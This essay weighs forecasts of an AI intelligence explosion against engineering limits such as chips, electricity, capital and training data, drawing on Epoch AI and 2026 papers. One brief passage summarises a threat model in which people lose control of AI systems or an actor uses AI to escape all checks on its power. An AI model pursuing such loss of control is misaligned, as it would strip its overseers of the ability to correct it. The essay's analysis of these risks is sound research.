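# Superintelligence Forecasts and the Engineering Limits on Building Advanced AI

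## The forecast of rapid superintelligence and the engineering objection to it

Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. Nobody has built it yet. Those who think it could come soon usually expect machines to take over AI research, with each generation helping to build the next, so that years of progress happen in months. They call this speed-up an intelligence explosion. Many forecasts of existential risk from AI (the risk that it kills humanity or permanently takes away its control of the future) depend on it. The engineering objection is that building AI takes chips, electricity, data, experiments, working time and contact with the physical world, and that greater intelligence does not make these immediately available.

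Laid out as a chain, the forecast runs like this:

1. More inputs (chips, data, research effort) give better AI.
2. Better AI takes over the work of AI research.
3. Automated research produces still better AI, which does research faster again, so progress accelerates.
4. The acceleration lasts long enough to reach superintelligence.
5. Superintelligence gains the power to cause a catastrophe.

Whether such a system would want to use that power is a separate dispute, about its goals, and the engineering objection leaves it alone.

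### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician Irving John Good gave the classic account of the self-improving loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make (passage reproduced at organism.earth). Good also guessed that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that guess has held up well. But the argument doesn't specify how quickly each machine would design the next. If one machine took ten years to design a better one, and that one took twenty years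 to design its successor, every premise would be satisfied without an intelligence explosion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put a rate in. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the online reading guide *Superintelligence 6* takes chapter by chapter, has this equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is optimisation power (the effort going into improving the system) and *R* is recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). If a human team supplies constant effort and *R* is also constant, intelligence grows linearly. If the system does the work itself, so that *O* grows in proportion to *I*, and *R* stays constant, growth is exponential. If *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, growth is linear again, and if *R* rises faster than that, growth slows down even though the system keeps getting more intelligent.

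Nobody can put numbers into Bostrom's equation as it stands, because he offered no unit of intelligence, but it does show where people disagree. He distinguished a slow takeoff (decades or centuries from human level to superintelligence), a moderate one (months or years) and a fast one (minutes to days). One participant in *Superintelligence 6* found the case for the faster end weak, because the reasons for expecting low recalcitrance were mostly one-time gains, such as spare hardware and a store of human writing for the AI to absorb. A faster takeoff would then depend on an enormous rise in optimisation power, which automated research would have to supply.

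### Two early objections

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, questioned the strength of the self-improvement loop in a 2008 blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expected a fast takeoff. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. Hanson granted that tools help to improve tools. But he argued that in a real economy dozens of factors develop together, including several such loops, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two factors that speed each other up, and omits diminishing returns, will predict an explosion, but a real explosion requires a loop much stronger than everything damping it. Hanson used the example of Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse,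 hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never took over any industry. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he suspected the same was true of AI. Even twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply it only about a million times, and he understood Yudkowsky's forecast to require a gain of some twenty orders of magnitude within roughly a week. Yudkowsky rejected that reading. He allowed some years to reach a critical point and said that an explosion lasting two years would still support his argument.

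François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software library Keras, criticized the forecast's idea of intelligence in a November 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a mind solves problems only as part of a larger system of body, tools, culture and other people, and that its surroundings now limit it more than the brain does. He also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. Science already improves itself, because discoveries yield better instruments and better-trained scientists, but Chollet saw only linear progress. He reasoned that each field gets harder as it grows and that some other part of the system always becomes the bottleneck. In a later post, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet added that there is an upper bound on how efficient intelligence can be,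 and compared improving it to making a ball rounder, until at some point it is round enough.

Yudkowsky answered the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. He wrote that differences between humans show little about what intelligence beyond the human level could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee gives no hint of a moon landing. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself and in three days surpassed what humans had learned about the game. He agreed that recent scientific progress had looked roughly linear, but blamed human bureaucracy.

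Yudkowsky's most useful passage is his guess that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, and they had computers but no new physical experiments, progress might be only 50 times faster. He had no data for this figure, but it shows a leading proponent conceding a bottleneck that removes 95 per cent of the gain. A fiftyfold speedup would still be an explosion. The guess also clarifies the dispute, since both men accept that bottlenecks exist and disagree about their size. Go is a less helpful example than Yudkowsky suggested, because the game provides a perfect, instant score and only some parts of AI research have anything similar.

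### Later, slower, or weaker

People who make the engineering objection often run together three claims that have different consequences.

Some say that superintelligence will arrive later than forecast because chips and power stations take years to build, data may run short, and AI that writes good code may still be far from running a research programme. This objection applies to the first two links, from inputs to better AI and from better AI to automated research, but not to what happens afterwards. Even if machines can't do all of AI research until 2045, the loop could still run its course within a year from then.

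Others say that improvement will stay slow even after machines do the research, because ideas get harder to find or experiments need scarce computing power. They dispute both the acceleration and the step from acceleration to superintelligence. Such a critic could accept that research will be automated next year and still expect gradual progress, with time to notice problems along the way. Hanson's doubts about the strength of the feedback loop partly fit this objection, but he mainly doubted that a single project could get far ahead of all the others, and he allowed that the AI sector as a whole might grow very quickly.

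The remaining claim is that a superintelligence could do less in the world than its builders hope or fear. It would still have to wait for cells to divide, factories to be built, and people and organisations to adopt what it invents, a process called diffusion. Chollet's remarks on high-IQ people fall under this claim, which disputes the step from superintelligence to catastrophic power. Yudkowsky replied that a greater intelligence finds routes that a lesser one cannot recognise as routes. His example was that nobody in 1517 could have told from the design of an air conditioner that it would cool a house. This is a fair warning against declaring things impossible, but it gives no estimate of how long an unrecognised route would take.

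In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argued against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. He argued that research is messy and that progress depends on handling data and on intuition, which coding skill does not replace. While building a model called Tülu 3, for example, he and his colleagues found by luck, rather than by optimising for it, that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved mathematics and reasoning. A commenter who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is likely replied that the scenario already allows for this, because its largest speed-ups begin only when AI matches the best human researchers at the whole job, including the messy parts. If so, the messiness of research is a reason to expect that moment later, but it is weak evidence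 about the pace of progress afterwards. Lambert's other objection does concern the pace. He doubted that AI companies would give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of computing power when it is so scarce inside those companies.

### Terms and yardsticks

Compute is computing power. AI companies use it to train final models (training compute), test ideas (experiment compute) and run trained models (inference compute). Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that reaches the same level with half the compute doubles algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

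*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assumes that better software alone doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months, a rate taken from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). At that rate, a company whose chips supply 100 units of training compute could do the work of 400 units with the same chips nine months later. If it had also doubled its chips, its effective compute would be 800 units. In a software-only intelligence explosion, the chips stay fixed and all the growth comes from better algorithms, data and code, with each doubling arriving sooner than the last.

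The 400 units yield a more capable model, but running more copies of it depends on a separate improvement in inference efficiency. Forecasts of the loop need an estimate of how many extra researchers a smarter model is worth, which Chan and colleagues admit remains unclear.

The standard measure of whether the loop sustains itself is the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If research is fully automated and chips are fixed, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below. This calculation leaves out other inputs. Their effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A haulage firm with ten lorries gains almost nothing from its thousandth driver, because σ is well below 1 and the scarcer input limits output. The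 lorries are a bottleneck, an input or step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the rest becomes.

The time horizon is one of two measures of how capable AI systems have become. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. The evaluation group METR pays professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may work for far less than two hours. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes,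 always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest. The human times are those of capable newcomers to a project, who are slower than people who know the code. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is broader and combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. It uses a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. The method estimates how hard each test is from the results of models that took several of them, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder tests. The index therefore keeps working after models have mastered the older tests. Its units are a convention,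 which *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150. A sudden steepening of the index could reveal an acceleration in progress, but there is no rule for converting points into the ability to do research.

### The proponents' case in 2026

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has authors from inside and outside AI companies, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They focus on the software-only route because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while producing new chips requires years of construction.

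They describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and that workforce then builds AI systems that enlarge it further. They estimate that OpenAI's inference compute can generate about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day. On one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for a job that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, the compute could do 20 million researcher-days of work every day, or between 2 million and 200 million if they allow for a factor of ten error either way. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models, and that the company uses all of its inference compute for research and none for customers.

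The estimate also counts only inference compute. Twenty million automated researchers would have to share whatever experiment compute a few thousand people share now. Chan and colleagues argue that a tenfold cut in today's human researchers would surely slow progress a great deal. It probably would, but the haulage firm's deliveries would also collapse if it lost nine in ten of its drivers, even if it had no use for a thousandth. The harm from cutting researchers therefore doesn't show that adding millions more would help.

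The forecast bases its timing on METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, AI would be able to complete several-month research projects by mid-2028. The forecast describes this projection as tentative. That caution is justified because METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and most of the extrapolation is above that limit.

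The authors themselves list four frictions that work against the loop:

- Returns diminish. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, and extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work.
- Research needs compute for experiments and data for training, and the supply of either may grow too slowly.
- Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest.
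- Some processes simply take time. A large training run can last three months or more.

They think the loop could overcome these obstacles, though the strength of their support varies. On diminishing returns, they cite central estimates of *r* above 1, with wide uncertainty. They describe the evidence on compute as mixed, and expect data to be a tighter constraint in fields such as biology, where feedback from the physical world is slow, than in coding. For hard-to-automate tasks, their theoretical model shows that fast enough automation of both hardware and software research could in principle overcome the obstacle. They have no direct evidence either way on slow processes. They conclude that a "coherent pathway" to an explosion exists and fits what is known, but that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to set one off. This is much weaker than a prediction,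 but it is enough to support their main requests, that governments require better data from the companies and prepare in advance.

On the last link, they concede that even AI that surpasses humans generally might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They still think disaster could follow if society fails to adapt in time, if people lose control of the systems, or if a government or company uses its lead to escape every check on its power. In that last case, the AI need not seize power itself. Physical delays can also slow defence more than attack. An engineered virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into each person.

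## Chips, electricity and money

The forecast's first link, from more inputs to better AI, has depended heavily on ever larger training runs. Researchers measure a run's size in FLOP, the number of additions and multiplications it takes. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, to train Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Keeping up that growth takes more chips every year, and more memory, buildings, electricity and money to support them.

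### From silicon wafer to working data centre

An AI chip starts in a fabrication plant, or fab, where machines print circuits onto silicon wafers. Another factory then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging. The memory must be fast because the processor sits idle when data reaches it too slowly. Server makers then mount the packaged chips in racks, and a data-centre operator provides the building, the cooling and the power.

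New fabs take the longest. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, broke ground on its first Arizona fab in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Anyone who wants far more chips in 2028 therefore depends mostly on fabs that already exist or are under construction.

Prices and shipments are a better guide to the supply of packaging and memory than construction dates are. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* found that these two steps were then limiting chip production. By May 2026 high-bandwidth memory made up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A shortage would cause such a rise, but newer chips also carry more memory. Output can rise quickly where production lines already exist. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom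 shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs (Google's AI chips) in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled.

Companies can build data centers faster than chip factories. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to show that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Reusing a building is even faster. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* reports that Elon Musk's AI company filled a disused appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 processors in 122 days.

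A data centre can easily be finished before its electricity supply is ready. Epoch's 2024 study allowed three to five years for new power supply after a decision to build it, and the most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts had taken about five. Connecting to the existing grid also involves a wait, which varies by region. Some companies avoid this wait by generating their own power. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), Musk's company installed gas turbines for Colossus 2, the successor to the Memphis factory site, just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

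### How fast the stock of chips is growing

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Luke Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the same rate.

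Growth in new supply has slowed, though. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The stock is the sum of past sales minus retired chips, so if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too. The 3.3-fold average still includes the surge of 2023. The stock's growth may already have slowed, because Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest year's growth in raw computing capacity at 2.6-fold. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown in sales, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

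Training compute has grown faster than the stock of AI chips. Longer runs, lower-precision arithmetic and a larger share of the world's chips can each make up the difference, but only for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Using all of it would give them a one-time increase of three to five times. If their training compute grew fivefold a year while the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold, that increase would cover the difference for about two years.

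The largest single sites show a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, but its list of planned sites points to slower growth. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million around January 2028. Between those dates, the record would double about every ten months, unless a site missing from the list overtakes Hyperion.

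### From a site's power to a training run

Colossus 2 is used as an example here because Epoch has published figures for both its power and its chips. In August 2026 it had 946 megawatts of IT power (power for the computers, excluding cooling) and the equivalent of 1.112 million H100s. That is about 850 watts per H100-equivalent, or 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at full speed.

Chips never run at full speed throughout a training run, because they wait for data and for each other. Meta's Llama 3.1, which Epoch used as a reference in 2024, took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. At full speed those chips would have done about 10²⁶, so Meta achieved a utilisation of about 40 per cent. Three months is 7.8 million seconds. If Colossus 2 ran one job for three months at the same utilisation, the total would be:

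$$1.112\times10^{6}\ \text{chips} \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 0.4 \times 7.8\times10^{6}\ \text{s} \approx 3.5\times10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about seven times the estimate for Grok 4, and 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double it. A real run would probably be smaller, because Musk's company shares the site with Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor, and all three also need chips to serve customers and test research ideas.

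### What Epoch expected in 2024

The 2024 study examined how large a training run could be by 2030 if companies kept quadrupling training compute each year. For each of four constraints, the researchers estimated the supply in 2030 and calculated the largest run it would allow. They assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that one company could gather only about 10 to 40 per cent of the available chips and distributed power. Latency, the fourth constraint, is the minimum time a run's successive steps take, since some calculations must wait for the results of earlier ones.

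| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | set by hardware and network design | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

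The researchers concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. They expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

The power estimate left only a small margin. A run of that size would be 5,000 times larger than Llama 3.1's, which needed 27 megawatts. The researchers expected hardware to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or some 6 gigawatts. They projected that US data-centre capacity would grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with other uses taking 60 and leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company held a third of that and put 80 per cent of its share into one run, it would have about 8 gigawatts for the run.

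Power for the biggest sites has since grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), New Carlisle, a site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, had reached 1,037 megawatts by November 2026. Together with Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, it had 2.8 gigawatts of IT power, compared with about 3 gigawatts for all the AI data centres in North America at the end of 2023. The power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a 5-gigawatt campus would open in late 2028, well within the study's range.

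In this projection, the supply of chips now looks less certain than the supply of power. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4, released in July 2025. Fourfold annual growth would reach that level by the end of 2029, but growth of 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for new chips, would take until early 2032. Power would suffice in either case. A 300-day run of that size, using 8-bit arithmetic on chips like those in Colossus 2, would need about 8 gigawatts and nearly 10 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's follow-up report, *AI in 2030*, still judged that growth could continue to 2030. It listed a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons why it might not.

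### Which limit binds first

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that, under governments' stated policies, data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030. Asianet Newsable's report on the projection attributed about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities. Enlit World put 2025 use at about 485 terawatt-hours, so AI would add about 390 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 44 gigawatts. The agency said delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were holding growth back. It also found that planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can now support.

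That projection is hard to reconcile with chip stocks growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030. At single sites, computing capacity has doubled every seven months and power every ten, which implies that computing capacity per watt has improved about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, power use would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year, or roughly tenfold in four years. Epoch AI estimates that AI now draws tens of gigawatts. Even from 10 gigawatts, a tenfold rise would add 90, twice what the IEA projects for AI. Either the IEA's projection is too low, which is possible because it assumes no new policies, or compute growth will slow well before 2030.

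For now, though, chips seem to be the tighter limit. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI. Because so much of the money goes into chips, a company can pay several times the usual price for electricity rather than leave them switched off. This makes gas turbines worth buying even when grid power would be much cheaper. High-bandwidth memory and space in a leading fab have no quick substitutes, and in November 2026 Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply. The IEA figures suggest that power could become the main limit later in the decade.

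China has plenty of energy, but US export controls restrict its access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units on satellite images and used the amount of heat those units could remove to estimate how much power the computers could use. Estimates of Huawei's chip sales suggested which chips the site contained. They estimated that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power.

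Part of the gap comes from the chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, while the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2 have about 2.5 times. Huawei's chips also need more power for the same performance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's power at 170 megawatts, or 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, about two and a half times the figure for Colossus 2. By the same calculation as before, Horinger could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy the whole site for half a year.

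China has nearly half as much data-centre capacity as the United States but has received only about a seventh as much AI compute since 2022. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

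The supply of high-bandwidth memory is one limit on Chinese chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that Chinese production will reduce the ratio to 11 by 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its chips would provide only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, because Nvidia would get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. A Chinese intelligence explosion would therefore have to begin with far fewer chips than an American one, unless Chinese companies rented chips abroad or export rules changed.

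### Who pays

AI companies and their suppliers already spend close to $1 trillion a year on equipment and buildings, according to Epoch AI. Until recently, the largest cloud companies could pay their share from their earnings. In June 2026, Epoch found that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to spend more on capital than they generated in operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth at this pace increasingly depends on outside investors.

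So far investors have been willing to lend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the case of Anthropic, which announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows this money, buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the guaranteed debt and asked for 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Five data-centre projects borrowed another $15.2 billion, and Google promised support if the tenant stopped paying.

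The money also arrives at about the same pace as the equipment, in roughly 16 stages over a little more than a year. Epoch concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading companies. But the guarantees leave much of the risk with Broadcom and Google, which profit from selling more TPUs. A sharp fall in AI revenue would hurt the borrower, its suppliers and its lenders together, and make the next round of loans harder to arrange.

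The Information called capital, not compute, the primary bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. It also cited an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion. Capital may be the main bottleneck for some borrowers but not others. Companies that buy chips to rent them out face the cost of credit more directly than a leading AI company with a supplier's guarantee behind it.

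In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put the company's bill for chips, data centres and related services at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in a securities filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic also made an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. This suggests that even one of the richest buyers could not get enough compute on ordinary terms.

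Better AI can bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, slower than the one through software. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, so the loop is already running. But investment can't grow faster than the economy forever. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 per cent of US output in early 2026, double its earlier share, and three more doublings would take it to 11 per cent. By then, AI would have to be earning money across much of the economy, or investors would have to expect it to do so soon.

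### Getting more out of each chip

Those who expect rapid progress reply that chip counts leave out how much more each chip can do. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch's researchers estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one much steeper case, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

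Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely with the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one earlier study that found declines of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Another found a 24.5-fold decline for the mathematics benchmark MATH 500 but only 3.2-fold for AIME 2024, which has harder competition problems.

A 13-fold fall in cost over a year doesn't mean that a fixed stock of chips can do 13 times the work, because some of the fall comes from newer chips, which are in short supply, and some may come from sellers accepting lower profits. But a large part comes from smaller and better-trained models, which also run on old chips. Hardware design also brings gains that measures of raw speed miss, because running an AI agent depends on memory and communication between chips as well as on arithmetic. Li estimated that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold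 in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

This reply is strong for inference compute, because if AI can already do a research task, falling costs soon make it possible to run many more copies. It is weaker for the most capable models, because lowering the price of matching last year's score doesn't by itself produce a higher one. Efficiency gains also haven't ended the shortage. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

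Proponents also point out that computing is far from its physical limits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that today's chip technology could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. A more radical design might improve efficiency about a million-fold before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The paper also estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, assuming that AI's share of electricity rises a hundredfold and solar power increases the total supply 3,000-fold. It describes these estimates as rough and excludes human constraints such as regulation. The estimates make it unlikely that compute will hit a hard ceiling soon, but building a fab still takes three years.

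### If compute growth slows

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so slower chip growth affects only one of the two factors. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, one of the low estimates Cunningham and colleagues list, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If growth in training compute halves to 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, and each doubling takes about a third longer. If training compute stops growing, each doubling takes about two and a half times as long as it did with fivefold growth. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, stopping growth in training compute makes each doubling take only 1.7 times as long.

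These calculations probably understate the effect of a slowdown in chips, because they treat better algorithms as independent of more compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute, and they expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may come to limit compute. Some algorithmic methods help only in large models, and finding them takes experiments. If better algorithms need more compute, a slowdown in chips would slow both parts of effective compute.

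A forecast of automated research by 2028 depends mostly on chips already on order and sites already under construction, so shortages of fabs and power stations can do little to prevent it from coming true. Epoch AI reports an October 2026 estimate by Jason Li that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on leading models. Shortages matter far more if automating research takes training runs hundreds of times larger than today's. The chips for those runs would come from fabs that nobody has built, and each year of slower growth would push the date back.

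## Training data and feedback

Larger training runs need more text as well as more chips. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in passages that people wrote. Each wrong guess slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. A model with more parameters can learn more, but only if it has more text to learn from. Without more text, extra chips bring smaller and smaller gains.

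Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, use a rule that earlier experiments suggested: a given amount of compute goes furthest with about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a run of *C* FLOP calls for *D* tokens, where

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

A hundred times as much compute therefore calls for ten times as much text. For a training run the size of Grok 4's, the rule gives about 40 trillion tokens.

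### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is too low in quality to help a model, so they assumed that developers could use only 10 to 40 per cent of it. They also assumed that training on the same text several times could multiply the supply by up to five. The result was an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

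"Will we run out of data?", a 2024 paper, estimates that the web grows by at most about 10 per cent a year, while the largest training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. It forecasts that training sets will match the stock of public human-written text in about 2028, with an 80 per cent chance that this happens between 2026 and 2032.

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. In June 2024 they moved the date to 2028, for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to train models better than books and scientific papers did, which made the stock of good text five times larger. Training repeatedly on the same text had also proved nearly as useful as training on new text, up to a point. Both corrections increased the supply, so the 2028 date could move again. Chan and colleagues also warn that internet data will grow too slowly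 to support even the present pace of progress past 2028, but they take this from Villalobos and colleagues, so it is not an independent estimate.

The date also depends on chip supply. The stock would be enough for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times larger than Grok 4's. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it will reach that level in mid-2028. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate for new chips, it will get there in mid-2030.

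Developers could reach the limit sooner, though, because they often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. This practice, called overtraining, lets them use a smaller model that costs less to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, the text would run out at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2 could do roughly that much computation in three months using 8-bit arithmetic.

### Ways to stretch the supply

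Training repeatedly on the same data can't add much to the 300 trillion figure, which already includes repeated passes. Each further pass teaches the model less than the one before.

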